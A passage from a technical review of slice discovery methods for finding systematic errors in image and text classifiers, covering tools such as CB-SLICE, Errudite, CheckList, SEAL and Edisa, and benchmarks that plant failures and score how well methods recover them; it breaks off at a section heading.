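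The threshold seems easy to pass by chance. A window may contain as few as five objects, so a single error can produce a slope far above 0.2, and GH-ESD keeps the steepest slope from many windows. However, a stricter version that required a statistically significant correlation performed almost identically on the benchmark, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the original.

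GH-ESD returned 102 slices. The judge matched 74% of them to one of the researchers' failures, and the matched slices covered 90% of those failures. The same language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated hypotheses and served as the judge, so the matching may have been biased toward its own wording.

GH-ESD writes free-form sentences, so it can name a failure that nobody listed in advance. But most of its success came from failures that a language model could guess from the task description. Precision-at-10 was 0.62 with those guesses alone, 0.21 with only the hypotheses drawn from the data, and 0.73 with both. On another benchmark, NICO++, the planted failures involved six contexts, such as grass and dim lighting. The task description named all six, so the result does not show that GH-ESD would have proposed them without the list.

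*GH-ESD* acknowledges that its generated hypotheses may be incomplete and that statistical tests may miss failures with few examples in the data. For instance, "Cars occluded severely by trees" had too few examples for a conclusive test. The paper recommends combining automated discovery more closely with human reasoning.

### Describing failures by the classifier's own concepts

All of the descriptions above rely on a second model. CB-SLICE, which Konforti and colleagues published in 2026, takes its descriptions from the classifier itself, which must be a concept bottleneck model. This kind of classifier predicts named concepts, such as "blond hair" or "medium size", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. If the label is wrong, the model has either mispredicted a concept or predicted the wrong label from correct concepts.

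CB-SLICE begins by looking for the concepts that most affect the labels of misclassified images. It sets one concept at a time to "absent" and then to "present", and measures how much the predicted label changes:

$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D\big(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\Vert\,\hat y\big)+\hat c_i\,D\big(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\Vert\,\hat y\big).$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability of concept $i$, and $\hat y$ is the original set of label probabilities. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

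Suppose the model gives an image a 70% probability of "medium size" and an 80% probability of "waterbird". Setting "medium size" to absent lowers the waterbird probability to 30%, a divergence of 0.58, and setting it to present raises the probability to 90%, a divergence of 0.04. The concept's score is 0.3 × 0.58 + 0.7 × 0.04, or about 0.20. A concept that made no difference to the label would score 0. CB-SLICE averages these scores over the errors in each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts.

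Next, it clusters the misclassified images with a Gaussian mixture model, using only the predictions for those concepts. Two extra terms in the objective favour clusters whose members share both their true and their predicted concepts. The clusters contain only errors, so each has an error rate of 100% and the rates can't be used to compare them.

To describe a cluster, CB-SLICE changes the concepts again and measures how much each change affects the image's cluster membership. It uses the concepts with the largest effect as the description. The description therefore explains why the images were grouped together, and CB-SLICE measures effects on the label only in the first step.

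The descriptions also include whether the classifier predicted each concept correctly, which can make them more precise. Waterbirds is a set of composite images in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. One discovered slice contained landbirds that the classifier misclassified as waterbirds. The background alone could not explain these errors, because the classifier correctly classified roughly 80% of the landbirds on water. CB-SLICE showed that the classifier had also wrongly predicted that the birds in the slice were medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds.

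In other slices, the classifier recognizes the concepts correctly but predicts the wrong label. This happened with blond men without big noses in CelebA, where the task was to predict a person's sex. Only about 1.5% of the men fit that description, compared with about 22% of the women. More examples of such men might help, whereas fixing the waterbird error would require better recognition of size.

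Konforti and colleagues also compared descriptions of a CelebA slice in which the classifier had mistaken women for men. Bias-to-Text described it as "native" and Domino as "man". Konforti and colleagues warn that such descriptions could lead developers to the wrong remedy and perpetuate inequalities. "Native" looks like a bias of the models behind Bias-to-Text. Domino's description is less strange, because subtracting the average woman from women who resemble men could leave a vector that points towards men, but "man" still doesn't identify the feature that misled the classifier. The comparison is a single example, and Konforti and colleagues built Domino's phrase list for CelebA from CB-SLICE's concepts, with a male and a female version of each.

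CB-SLICE works only with concept bottleneck models, whose failures may differ from those of an ordinary classifier. On images of waterbirds on land, an ordinary network was 75.0% accurate, while two concept bottleneck models were 47.7% and 63.6% accurate. A developer who trains such a model only to diagnose an existing classifier may therefore explain the new model's mistakes instead of the classifier's. Konforti and colleagues point out that a developer can also build a concept bottleneck model on top of an existing network.

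CB-SLICE can combine its concepts in unexpected ways. In a task of adding two handwritten digits, it found that the classifier was misreading some 3s on the right as 2s. But it cannot identify a cause outside its concept set, and Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that it needs annotations that are complete and can describe the failures. They designed their tests to meet this condition. For Waterbirds, they added four backgrounds to a standard list of 112 bird features. For the digits, they had planted a spurious correlation with the colour red, and they included "red" as a concept.

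## Error analysis for text classifiers

Methods for photographs have to infer or generate the attributes that describe a slice, but a program can check for many of them directly in text, such as whether a question includes "how many" or a review mentions a dentist. Text is also easy to edit. If a developer suspects that a name in a sentence caused an error, they can replace the name and run the classifier again, which tests the cause more directly than grouping errors does.

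Text embeddings tend to place texts on the same topic close together, but a classifier may fail on a feature such as negation, which occurs in texts on every topic. Clustering the embeddings can then split one failure among many topics, or return a topic that has little to do with the errors.

### Testing a person's hypothesis

Researchers have often analysed text models' errors by reading a sample and sorting it by hand. In *Errudite* (2019), Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues surveyed ten papers that did this and found that they sampled 50 to 200 errors, frequently less than 5% of the total. Their tool instead lets a user write a query that selects every input meeting a precise condition, including those the model got right.

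They demonstrated it on BiDAF, a model that answers questions by selecting a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. Four of the ten experts in their user study suspected that BiDAF usually recognises what type of answer a question calls for, such as a person, but picks the wrong person if the paragraph names several. A query found 192 errors that fit this description, 5.7% of all errors. But on average, competing entities made almost no difference to BiDAF's accuracy. It was exactly right on 80% of questions whose answer was a named entity (such as a person, date or organisation), and on 79% of those where the paragraph contained another entity of the same type.

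Errudite can also rewrite a whole group of inputs by rule. Wu and colleagues replaced the wrongly chosen entity in each of the 192 cases with the symbol "#". BiDAF then gave the right answer in 91 cases and a different wrong answer in 56. In the other 45, it selected the same phrase, which now contained the meaningless symbol. The competing entity seems to have contributed to many of these errors, although questions with such entities were no harder overall. The test may exaggerate the entity's role, because removing a model's first choice can make it pick its second choice, whatever caused the mistake.

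The ten participants in the user study had each built between one and six question-answering models. Wu and colleagues first asked them to write queries for error groups that BiDAF's developers had labelled by hand in a sample of 50 errors. One group was "imprecise answer boundaries". Participants rated the accuracy of their own versions at 4.8 out of 5, but those versions covered from 13.8% to 45.2% of BiDAF's errors. One participant counted answers that were off by at most two words at either end, while another counted inexact answers whose overlap with the correct one scored above 0.7. The phrases that slice discovery methods return are probably open to equally varied readings.

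Participants then explored the model freely and reported an average of 2.1 findings each. They rated Errudite 4.9 out of 5 for making findings easier to reach than existing methods did. There was no comparison group, so these results show that participants liked the tool but not that it led them to better conclusions.

A query can only select texts already in the dataset, which may contain few examples of a particular construction. CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), helps testers write new examples. It provides a list of language capabilities to check, such as vocabulary, negation and the order of events, and three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction, such as swapping one place name for another. A directional test makes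 a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive. In 2019, Google's commercial sentiment model failed 20.8% of the place-name tests and 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase.

CheckList also exposed failures that a search of the held-out data would probably have missed. Ribeiro and colleagues tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, that they had trained on film reviews. On held-out reviews containing a negation, the models were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate, only about a point below their overall accuracy, so the slice "contains a negation" does not stand out. But on sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", BERT failed 74.0% of the time and RoBERTa 30.2%. These rates apply to sentences generated from templates, so they don't indicate how often the failure would occur in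 real reviews.

Ribeiro and colleagues evaluated CheckList with two groups of users. The first was the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment model that had already gone through many rounds of testing. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it had not known about.

In the second study, a controlled experiment, 18 people with experience of language models had two hours to test a BERT model that detected duplicate questions. A third of them had no guidance, a third had the list of capabilities, and a third had both the list and tools for generating sentences from templates.

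| Average per participant | No guidance | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Sentences or pairs per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the list, which suggests that the main obstacle was thinking of what to test. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but a separate rater who had written no tests gave nearly identical totals. With only six people in each condition, the small difference between the last two columns could be due to chance.

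Other tools support similar work. Robustness Gym, which Goel and colleagues released in 2021, lets developers test subsets of the data, edited inputs and adversarial attacks in one toolkit. The Language Interpretability Tool can retrieve examples similar to a given one. Yuan, Vig and Rajani point out in *iSEA* (2022) that the tool doesn't describe what the retrieved examples have in common, so the user has to read them.

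### Searching for words that mark errors

A program can also propose the hypotheses. Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, treated each word as a yes/no attribute and searched for combinations that appear mainly in misclassified texts. This resembles the search over recorded attributes, but with thousands of attributes instead of a few dozen. Slice Finder did not finish any run on their data within 12 hours.

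Their method, Premise, chooses patterns by how much they help to compress the data. Suppose a dataset has $N_w$ texts that the classifier got wrong and $N_r$ that it got right, and a word appears in $n_w$ of the first and $n_r$ of the second. The number of bits needed to specify which texts contain the word is

$$\log_2\binom{N_w}{n_w}+\log_2\binom{N_r}{n_r}$$

if Premise encodes the two sets separately, and

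$$\log_2\binom{N_w+N_r}{n_w+n_r}$$

if it encodes them together. Take 500 wrong and 500 right predictions, and a word that appears in 100 texts. If 90 of those are errors, separate encoding takes about 403 bits and joint encoding 464, a saving of 61. If only 50 are errors, the saving is between 3 and 4 bits. Premise also has to pay for describing the pattern, and naming one word from a vocabulary of 1,000 already takes about 10 bits. It would therefore keep the first word but not the second.

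The same principle discourages redundant patterns, because a second pattern that covers the same texts adds little compression. Premise builds longer patterns by merging shorter ones, and a pattern can include alternatives, such as "what" together with any one of "color", "colors" or "colour". Each pattern must also pass a significance test at the 1% level. Hedderich and colleagues rely on the compression score to remove false positives, rather than correcting the test for the number of patterns tried. In tests on artificial data, Premise recovered the planted patterns almost perfectly, while most of the other methods did much worse.

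The researchers also applied Premise to a model that marks names of people, places and organisations in text. The model's F1 score was 0.93 on the dataset used to develop it but 0.61 on a broader collection called OntoNotes. Premise returned 190 patterns. Some pointed to differences in how the two datasets encode brackets or label possessives. Others consisted of words such as "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel". These led the researchers to Bible excerpts in OntoNotes that had no labels, so some apparent errors there may have been correct predictions.

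To test whether the patterns were useful, Hedderich and colleagues took the top 50 and retrained the model on five sentences containing each pattern. Averaged over 20 repetitions, F1 rose to 0.67, compared with 0.62 for randomly chosen sentences. The gain is modest, but it shows that the patterns led to more useful training data than random selection did.

iSEA, the tool that Yuan and colleagues developed, also searches for words and short phrases with high error rates. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, first narrows the vocabulary to those that help to predict errors, usually fewer than 500. iSEA then measures the error rate for each of these and for small combinations, keeping groups that contain at least 5% of the data and have an above-average error rate. It reports a p-value or confidence interval for each group and shows which words most influenced the classifier's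 predictions.

A word can describe a group of examples without explaining why the model gets them wrong. Yuan and colleagues trained a model on government documents to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy fell from 80% on similar documents to 72% on travel writing. "Island" was first on iSEA's list of error-prone words, and only 15 training examples contained it. But the errors appeared to have several causes. In one, the model seemed not to know that a botanical estate would have many flowers, and in another it failed to connect a financial centre with banks. Neither error has much to do with islands, and more training sentences with the word "island" might not fix either. One of the three engineers who tried iSEA also found some of its rules hard to interpret, such as those consisting of prepositions.

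### Clusters that follow topics

*SEAL* (Rajani, Liang and colleagues, 2022) applies the approach of image methods to text. It starts with the texts on which the classifier has the highest loss, usually the top 1% or 2%. It clusters these texts by the classifier's final-layer activations, using a version of k-means, then prompts GPT-3 to name the concept or topic that each cluster's texts share. The names for clusters of more than 25 texts were often as generic as "restaurant reviews", so *SEAL* keeps splitting clusters until each has fewer than 25.

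Rajani and colleagues then measured accuracy on every text in the evaluation set that matched a name, including correct predictions. Here are some of the groups they found in three collections of reviews:

| Reviews | Group | Size | Accuracy in group | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Clubs | 574 | 90% | 95% |
| Yelp | Dentists | 69 | 88% | 95% |
| Yelp | Waterfront businesses | 11 | 72% | 95% |
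| Amazon | *Eragon*, a novel | 28 | 67% | 89% |
| IMDB | Films starring "Bill" | 644 | 79% | 86% |

Nearly all the group names are topics, partly because the prompt asks for topics. There is no obvious reason why a sentiment classifier would have trouble with films starring someone called Bill. The smallest groups are also weak evidence of systematic errors. An accuracy of 72% on 11 reviews means three errors, and SEAL found the group by looking at errors. These groups would need to be tested on new reviews.

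Rajani and colleagues also describe a more plausible failure, which the user in their case study noticed by reading the highest-loss reviews. The classifier did badly on reviews by customers who had expected a bad experience but had a good one. Such reviews can be about any kind of business, so a list of topics would not show what they have in common. Some other groups had names such as "terrible food" but positive labels. Many of those labels turned out to be wrong, and the classifier was right. d'Eon and colleagues had found the same among the highest-loss Amazon reviews.

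DISCERN, which Menon and Srivastava published in 2024, likewise describes a text classifier's systematic errors in natural language.

InfEmbed, which groups errors by the training examples that influenced them, produced groups that were less topical on AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories. Wang and colleagues analysed a BERT model that was 93% accurate on 7,600 test articles and made 475 errors. They divided the articles into 25 slices and examined the nine that had at least ten articles and at most 10% accuracy. The model classified 3% of the 452 articles in these nine slices correctly, so the slices contained about 438 of the 475 errors.

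That coverage is impressive, but the groups resemble cells of the confusion matrix. One slice consisted of 45 business articles that the model classified as world news. Its examples mentioned Britain, Nigeria and the Ivory Coast, and Wang and colleagues suggest that country names may have misled the model. The slice alone can't confirm this because it leaves out correctly classified business articles that name a country. Replacing the country names, as Errudite's rules allow, would be a better test.

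The other slice Wang and colleagues describe had 139 articles, most of them labelled science and technology but classified as business. One reported Intel's profits and another covered a new Google product. They think these articles may be mislabelled, in which case the model's accuracy on them was higher than the reported 3%.

### Edisa and the DEIM benchmark

Hua, Jin and colleagues, in *Discover, Explain, Improve*, published in 2023, adapted Domino's mixture model to text and built a benchmark, DEIM, to evaluate it. Their method is called Edisa. It represents each text by three vectors: its embedding $z$, reduced to 128 dimensions; the classifier's predicted probabilities $\hat y$; and the error distance

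$$e=y-\hat y ,$$

where $y$ is the true label written as zeros and a one. The same difference appears in the simplified formula for InfEmbed. It lets Edisa separate confident mistakes from narrow ones, which Domino's label and predicted class cannot distinguish.

Edisa assumes that within each slice $S_j$ all three vectors follow Gaussian distributions. It scores how well a text $d$ fits the slice by

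$$L(d,S_j)=P(S_j)\,P(z_d\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(e_d\mid S_j)^{\lambda_E}\,P(\hat y_d\mid S_j)^{\lambda_Y},$$

where the exponents set the weight of each vector. Like Domino, it fits the slices by expectation-maximisation on labelled validation data. It then assigns each text to the slice with the highest score and marks a slice as an error slice if its accuracy falls below a threshold.

Edisa can also flag likely errors in new texts that have no labels. The error distance is then unknown, so Edisa sums the error-distance term over all possible labels. It flags a text if the best-fitting slice is an error slice.

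DEIM's first module measures what share of the flagged texts the classifier really got wrong. Hua and colleagues ran it on nine datasets with three types of classifier:

| Share of flagged texts that were errors | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edisa | 63.3% | 57.0% | 51.2% |
| Texts with the lowest confidence | 51.3% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| Domino | 50.7% | 46.7% | 37.7% |
| Random texts | 31.2% | 31.6% | 18.1% |

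Edisa did best, but simply flagging the texts the classifier was least confident about beat Domino and came within four points of Edisa on ELECTRA. The measure also doesn't count errors that a method fails to flag. On one sentiment dataset, Edisa flagged only 27 of BERT's predictions, and 13 of those were wrong.

The results depend heavily on the settings. On a grammar dataset, raising $\lambda_E$ from 0.2 to 0.5 cut the share of correct flags from 61% to 40%, and raising $\gamma$ to 1 left only one text flagged. Hua and colleagues suggest that a heavy weight on the embedding makes accuracy more even across slices, so few slices have a high error rate.

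The second module tests whether slices correspond to features a linguist would recognise. Hua and colleagues collected real errors on texts with a given feature, such as negation or a reflexive pronoun, and mixed them with randomly chosen texts. Edisa's error slices captured 59% of the target texts on average, but only 19% of the texts in those slices were targets. Domino's figures were 54% and 19%. The low precision is hard to interpret because Hua and colleagues describe each mixture as half targets, so random selection should give a precision of about 50%.

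Hua and colleagues then looked in ordinary data for features that were significantly more common inside an error slice than outside it. On a dataset of question pairs, clustering by the embedding alone linked 12.5% of the features to some slice, while the full version of Edisa linked 50%. They think the embedding groups sentences with similar meanings, so errors that share a grammatical feature end up in different slices. But they tested many features in each slice at the 5% level, so some of the links are probably due to chance.

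The third module uses the slices to improve results, for instance by reversing the flagged predictions. With two classes, this helps only if more than half of the flagged predictions are wrong. Average accuracy rose by 2.8 points for BERT and 2.9 for RoBERTa but fell by 0.2 for ELECTRA. Most of BERT's gain came from two toxicity classification datasets of comments mentioning gender or race. BERT misclassified 43% and 40% of randomly chosen comments from these datasets, so there were many errors to correct. On the six datasets unrelated to toxicity, the gain was at most 1.1 points.

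### Learning a slice from a few labels

The clustering methods so far find slices without human input on which errors belong together. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ijner and colleagues (2025) propose asking a person about a few well-chosen examples. Suppose a language model wrongly answers that Montreal is further north than London. The method might pick a similar question about Ulaanbaatar and Paris, and a person would say whether it shows the same kind of mistake. A second model learns from the person's answers to recognise members of the slice, and the method usually asks next about the examples that model is least certain about.

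Zhang and colleagues tested this in November 2025 on online comments, represented by the internal activations of Llama 3.1, an open language model. A small neural network trained on 250 of the 12,504 available labels identified comments in a slice called "disagree" with 85.8% accuracy. A simpler classifier using features from a sparse autoencoder reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once.

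Slices defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, took only a few hundred labels to learn accurately. For some slices defined by reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", accuracy barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that comments about one identity share vocabulary, while comments that provoke the same reaction vary more.

The 85.8% is hard to judge without knowing how common the slice is. If 15% of comments belonged to it, a program that always answered "no" would be 85% accurate. The experiment also used slices that people had already defined and labelled, so it measures how easily a model can learn to recognise a known slice, but not whether the method would help someone find a failure nobody had thought of.

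## How benchmarks plant slices and score recovery

Slice discovery methods are meant to find failures nobody knows about, so a classifier's real failures make a poor test of them. Suppose a method returns ten groups of images for the pneumothorax classifier, and one consists of collapsed lungs without drains. The other nine could be false alarms, or real failures that no radiologist has noticed. The classifier may also have failures that both the radiologists and the method missed. Without a full list of the classifier's failures, nobody can count the method's false alarms or misses.

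Plumb and colleagues point out that nobody can realistically list every group of real images on which a classifier fails, since that would mean thinking of every coherent group and checking the classifier on each. Some early studies measured the error rate of the returned groups, but a random handful of mistakes also does well on that measure. Other researchers looked through the groups and judged whether they made sense, which can expose a bad group but can't reveal failures the method missed. When Domino's developers ran it on the stock image classifier that had trouble with racing cars, they could see that the images in one group seemed to have nothing in common, but the output didn't show how many other failures the classifier had.

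Researchers plant a failure by choosing a group of examples and making a classifier fail on it. They then check whether a method can find the group without being told about it.

### Changing the training data

Eyuboglu and colleagues built a large benchmark of this kind to test Domino. Each test, which they call a setting, consists of a labelled dataset, a classifier that fails on at least one slice, and a record of which examples belong to that slice. They started from datasets that already had detailed annotations, including CelebA with its 40 facial attributes, ImageNet with its hierarchy of categories, 377,110 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions, and a set of 12-second EEG recordings. The annotations define the slices, so every planted slice has a meaning people can recognise.

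They then altered the data to recreate one of the three common causes of failure. For a rare slice, they cut a subclass down to between 1% and 10% of its class. For a noisy slice, they gave each member of a subclass a wrong label with a probability between 1% and 30%. For a spurious correlation, they selected examples so that the label and some other attribute had a correlation $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.8. If $n_y$ of the $n$ examples have a positive label and $n_c$ have the attribute, the number that must have both is

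$$n_{yc}=\alpha\,(n-1)\,s_y s_c+\frac{n_y n_c}{n},$$

where $s_y$ and $s_c$ are the standard deviations of the label and the attribute.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 portraits, half the people wear neckties and half wear glasses. If the two were uncorrelated, 2,500 people would wear both. At a correlation of 0.8, 4,500 would wear both, leaving only 500 with a tie but no glasses and 500 with glasses but no tie. A classifier could then detect ties with 90% accuracy by looking only for glasses. At a correlation of 0.2, the same shortcut would be 60% accurate.

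In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues work through this example with real portraits and a correlation of 0.8. Their classifier correctly classified 99.1% of people without ties, but only about half of those who wore glasses. Domino returned a group of 69 images, nearly all of people with glasses and no tie, and the ten top-ranked images in the group all belonged to the planted slice.

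Altering the data does not guarantee a failure. Eyuboglu and colleagues counted a setting as valid only if the trained classifier's accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower inside the slice than outside it. They ended up with 1,235 settings:

| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
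| EEG | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| All | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 |

In each setting, the method searches one set of examples for groups, and the researchers score it by applying those groups to a second set. A method therefore gets no credit for fitting peculiarities of the first set.

Eyuboglu and colleagues announced the release of the 984 natural-image classifiers in dcbench, a set of benchmarks for work on data. However, Yu and colleagues later counted 886 public settings. According to dcbench's *Tasks*, each problem comes with the classifier, its predictions and activations, the images' CLIP embeddings and the true slice labels for the test images. A solution is a list of predicted slice labels. Researchers can therefore compare methods without training classifiers.

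### Simulating the classifier

A trained classifier probably also fails on groups that nobody planted. A method that returns one of these instead of the planted slice has made a correct discovery but gets no credit for it.

To avoid this problem, Eyuboglu and colleagues made a further 1,603 settings with simulated classifiers, whose errors outside the slice are random. For natural images, a simulated classifier is right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% of the time outside it. For medical data, the figures are 40% and 80%.

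The simulation is unrealistic, though. Its errors fall evenly across the slice, whereas a real classifier that misses collapsed lungs without drains will probably miss small ones more often than large ones. The simulated classifier also makes many mistakes outside the slice. If a slice has 500 of a class's 10,000 images, it makes about 300 mistakes inside the slice and 2,375 outside. Simulated classifiers test whether a method can find a slice when there are no other systematic errors, but trained classifiers are needed to test whether it can cope with the errors that classifiers really make.

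Planting a slice may often fail. For rare slices of chest X-rays, there were 55 simulated settings but only 15 with trained classifiers, perhaps because many of the trained classifiers did not fail badly enough to qualify.

### Drawing the images

For SpotCheck, Plumb and colleagues simulated the images instead and trained real classifiers on them. Every image has a background and may contain squares, rectangles, circles or text. Each object can be normal-sized or small, blue or orange, and solid or striped. The background can be white or grey, and plain or speckled. Each dataset varies six to eight of these features and fixes the rest. Eight two-way features give only 256 combinations, so the researchers can describe every kind of image the classifier will see.

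The classifier detects squares, and each planted slice is defined by a combination of five to seven features. For example, a slice of images with a speckled background, a striped blue square and orange text has six features, because the presence of the square and the presence of the text each count as one. Slices with more features are rarer. If every feature is equally likely to take either of its two values, a five-feature slice contains about one image in 32 and a seven-feature slice about one in 128.

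Plumb and colleagues mislabelled all the images in the planted slices for training but not for testing. They then checked that the classifier was about 99% accurate outside those slices and almost always wrong inside them. They regard this as ruling out other failures. The classifier could still misclassify an entire group that made up one in every 128 images and remain 99% accurate. But the training labels outside the planted slices were all correct, so such a failure was unlikely.

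The benchmark has 100 test cases, each with one to three planted slices. The number of slices and the features in each slice vary independently, so the effect of each on the methods can be measured separately. Each method searched only the images with squares and could return at most ten groups.

When a classifier has several planted slices, the correct answer can be ambiguous. Suppose a classifier fails on every image that has stripes, a circle or both. One could call its failures "stripes" and "circles without stripes", or "circles" and "stripes without circles". Both pairs cover the same images, but a method that returned the second pair would score zero if the researchers had planted the first. SpotCheck avoids this by requiring any two planted slices to have opposite values on at least two features. This makes the scoring fair, but it also makes slices in the same classifier more closely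 related than randomly chosen ones.

Plumb and colleagues mislabelled whole slices because this was the most reliable way to plant the intended failures. Across 50 other test cases, flipping half the labels in each slice planted all the intended failures in 36, and flipping 30% did so in only five. Leaving the slices out of the training data never worked, probably because the classifiers learned to recognise squares well enough from the other images.

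### Planting failures in photographs

Plumb and colleagues repeated the procedure with COCO, a large collection of photographs annotated with the objects they show. The task was to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture. The less specific slices contained one kind of object, such as zebras. The more specific ones also required or excluded a second object, as in "elephants with people" or "bicycles without a backpack". Again, every training image in a planted slice had the wrong label.

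In this benchmark, planting a slice did not always make the classifier fail on it. Plumb and colleagues kept a classifier only if its recall, the share of target objects it detected, was at least 20 percentage points lower inside each planted slice than outside it. Of 90 classifiers, 65 met this criterion: 26 of 30 with one planted slice, 20 of 30 with two and 19 of 30 with three. These counts are about what one would expect if each slice had the same independent chance of producing the required drop in recall.

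The more specific slices were harder to plant. To reproduce the wrong labels on images of elephants with people, a classifier must distinguish them from the correctly labelled images of elephants without people, but it may instead learn to recognise elephants in general. In a smaller experiment on OpenImages photographs, each planted slice was a single kind of bird, and planting worked in 48 of 49 cases.

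These failures to plant slices could have distorted the results. Among the slices planted successfully, 54% were of the more specific kind in classifiers with one planted slice, but only 40% in classifiers with three. If methods have more trouble with specific slices, comparing the two groups would understate how much harder it is to find three slices than one. Plumb and colleagues therefore made two more sets of classifiers. The 82 classifiers in the first set differed in the number of planted slices but used only the less specific kind. The 70 in the second set had one slice each and differed only in how specific it was.

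A classifier may pass the check without having the intended failure. Suppose it recognises single zebras but misses herds. Its recall on zebras would be low enough to pass, and the researchers would record "zebras" as the slice, although a method that returned only herds would describe the failure more accurately.

### Scoring what a method returns

Precision-at-10 is still the usual measure. Konforti and colleagues used it in 2026, with this formula for classifiers that have several planted slices:

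$$\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\;\max_j\;\frac1{10}\sum_{r=1}^{10}\mathbf 1\big[x_{jr}\in S_i\big].$$

Here $S_i$ is one of $t$ planted slices and $x_{jr}$ is the example ranked $r$-th in group $j$. For each slice, the formula finds the group whose top ten examples match it best, then averages over the slices.

Taking the best match raises the scores of methods that return many groups. If a slice makes up 10% of the data, a random group of ten examples scores 0.10 on average, but the best of ten random groups averages about 0.26.

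The formula also ignores everything below tenth place. Konforti and colleagues therefore report what share of the whole matched group belongs to the slice. When they ran Domino on an ordinary network trained on Waterbirds, precision-at-10 was 0.53, but only 5% of the whole group belonged to the slice. Yu and colleagues also report average precision, which combines precision at many cut-offs. It was lower than precision-at-10 for all four methods they tested, on every type of slice.

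Precision-at-10 also takes no account of how much of the slice a method has found. Plumb and colleagues addressed this with four measures. The first, blindspot precision, is the share of a returned group $G$ that lies in a planted slice $S$:

$$\mathrm{BP}(G,S)=\frac{|G\cap S|}{|G|}.$$

A group belongs to the slice if this share is at least $\lambda_p$, which is 0.8 in SpotCheck. Blindspot recall is then the share of the slice covered by all the groups that belong to it, taken together:

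$$\mathrm{BR}(S)=\frac{\Big|\Big(\bigcup_{G:\,\mathrm{BP}(G,S)\ge\lambda_p}G\Big)\cap S\Big|}{|S|}.$$

A slice counts as found if its recall is at least $\lambda_r$, which is also 0.8 in SpotCheck. The discovery rate is the fraction of planted slices found. The false discovery rate is the fraction of returned groups that belong to no planted slice.

Suppose a planted slice has 100 images, and three methods return different outputs:

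| Output | Precision-at-10 | Recall with $\lambda_p=0.8$ | Found with both thresholds at 0.8? | Found with both at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 10, all in the slice | 1.0 | 10% | No | No |
| Two groups with no images in common, 36 of 40 and 45 of 50 in the slice | At least 0.6 | 81% | Yes | Yes |
| One group of 200, containing the whole slice | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0% | No | Yes |

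The first output has a perfect precision-at-10 but misses 90 of the 100 images. In the second, both groups have a blindspot precision of 0.9, so both belong to the slice. Together they cover 36 + 45 = 81 of its images, though neither group would be enough alone. The second output's precision-at-10 could still be as low as 0.6 if the four wrong images in the first group and the five in the second all ranked in their group's top ten.

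Half of the images in the third output are irrelevant, so it fails at a threshold of 0.8 and passes at 0.5, the value Plumb and colleagues used on COCO because real photographs are harder. Small differences near a threshold can also change the result. If the larger group in the second output had 43 correct images instead of 45, recall would be 79% and the slice would count as missed.

Plumb and colleagues included recall because a group that covers only part of a slice can mislead a user. In one of Domino's published examples, the planted slice was smiling people, but the images shown were of smiling women. A user might have concluded that the classifier was biased by gender.

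Konforti and colleagues object to giving methods credit for gathering a whole slice into one group. The slice "blond men" might contain separate failures on young men and on men with rosy cheeks, which may need different remedies. Plumb and colleagues' measure partly addresses this objection by letting several groups jointly cover a slice, but it relies on the user noticing that the groups belong together.

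In statistics, the false discovery rate is the expected share of reported findings that are false, but here a group can count as false even if the classifier fails on every image in it. For example, a group drawn half from one planted slice and half from another matches neither. Plumb and colleagues also leave out any test case in which a method found no slices, so the rate doesn't cover a method's output in the cases where it did worst.

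### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

The three causes in Domino's benchmark come from a survey of published failures, but the proportions differ. Of the 13 cases Eyuboglu and colleagues list, seven involve spurious correlations, such as software that seemed to predict a person's sex from the iris but may have relied on mascara. Five involve rare groups, and one involves noisy labels. In the benchmark, noisy labels account for 26% of the settings with trained classifiers and rare groups for 16%. A method's average score therefore depends partly on the mix of causes the researchers chose.

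SpotCheck's failures are less natural because every training image in a failing group has the wrong label, which Plumb and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely outside a benchmark. They leave open whether failures planted this way are easier or harder to find than natural ones, though mislabelling probably helps methods that use the classifier's activations. They also warn against treating discovery rates on SpotCheck as estimates for real images. They put more trust in its comparisons, such as whether more specific slices are harder to find, because these also held on COCO.

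Planted failures also tend to be large. The hip-fracture detector described earlier caught about 99% of other fractures and 91% of cervical ones. That eight-point gap helped motivate research on hidden groups, but it would be too small to count as a planted failure in either Domino's benchmark or the COCO experiments.

Researchers can also plant only slices that their annotations describe, and Yu and colleagues object that this may overlook other kinds of failure. They propose instead their nearest-neighbour measure of compactness, which requires no planted slices. On dcbench, this measure ranked four methods in the same order as precision-at-10 for rare and noisy slices, and swapped two of them for correlation slices. This is modest support, since there were only four methods and one was designed to optimise the new measure. A compact group may also lack a theme that a person can recognise.

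### Failures that nobody planted

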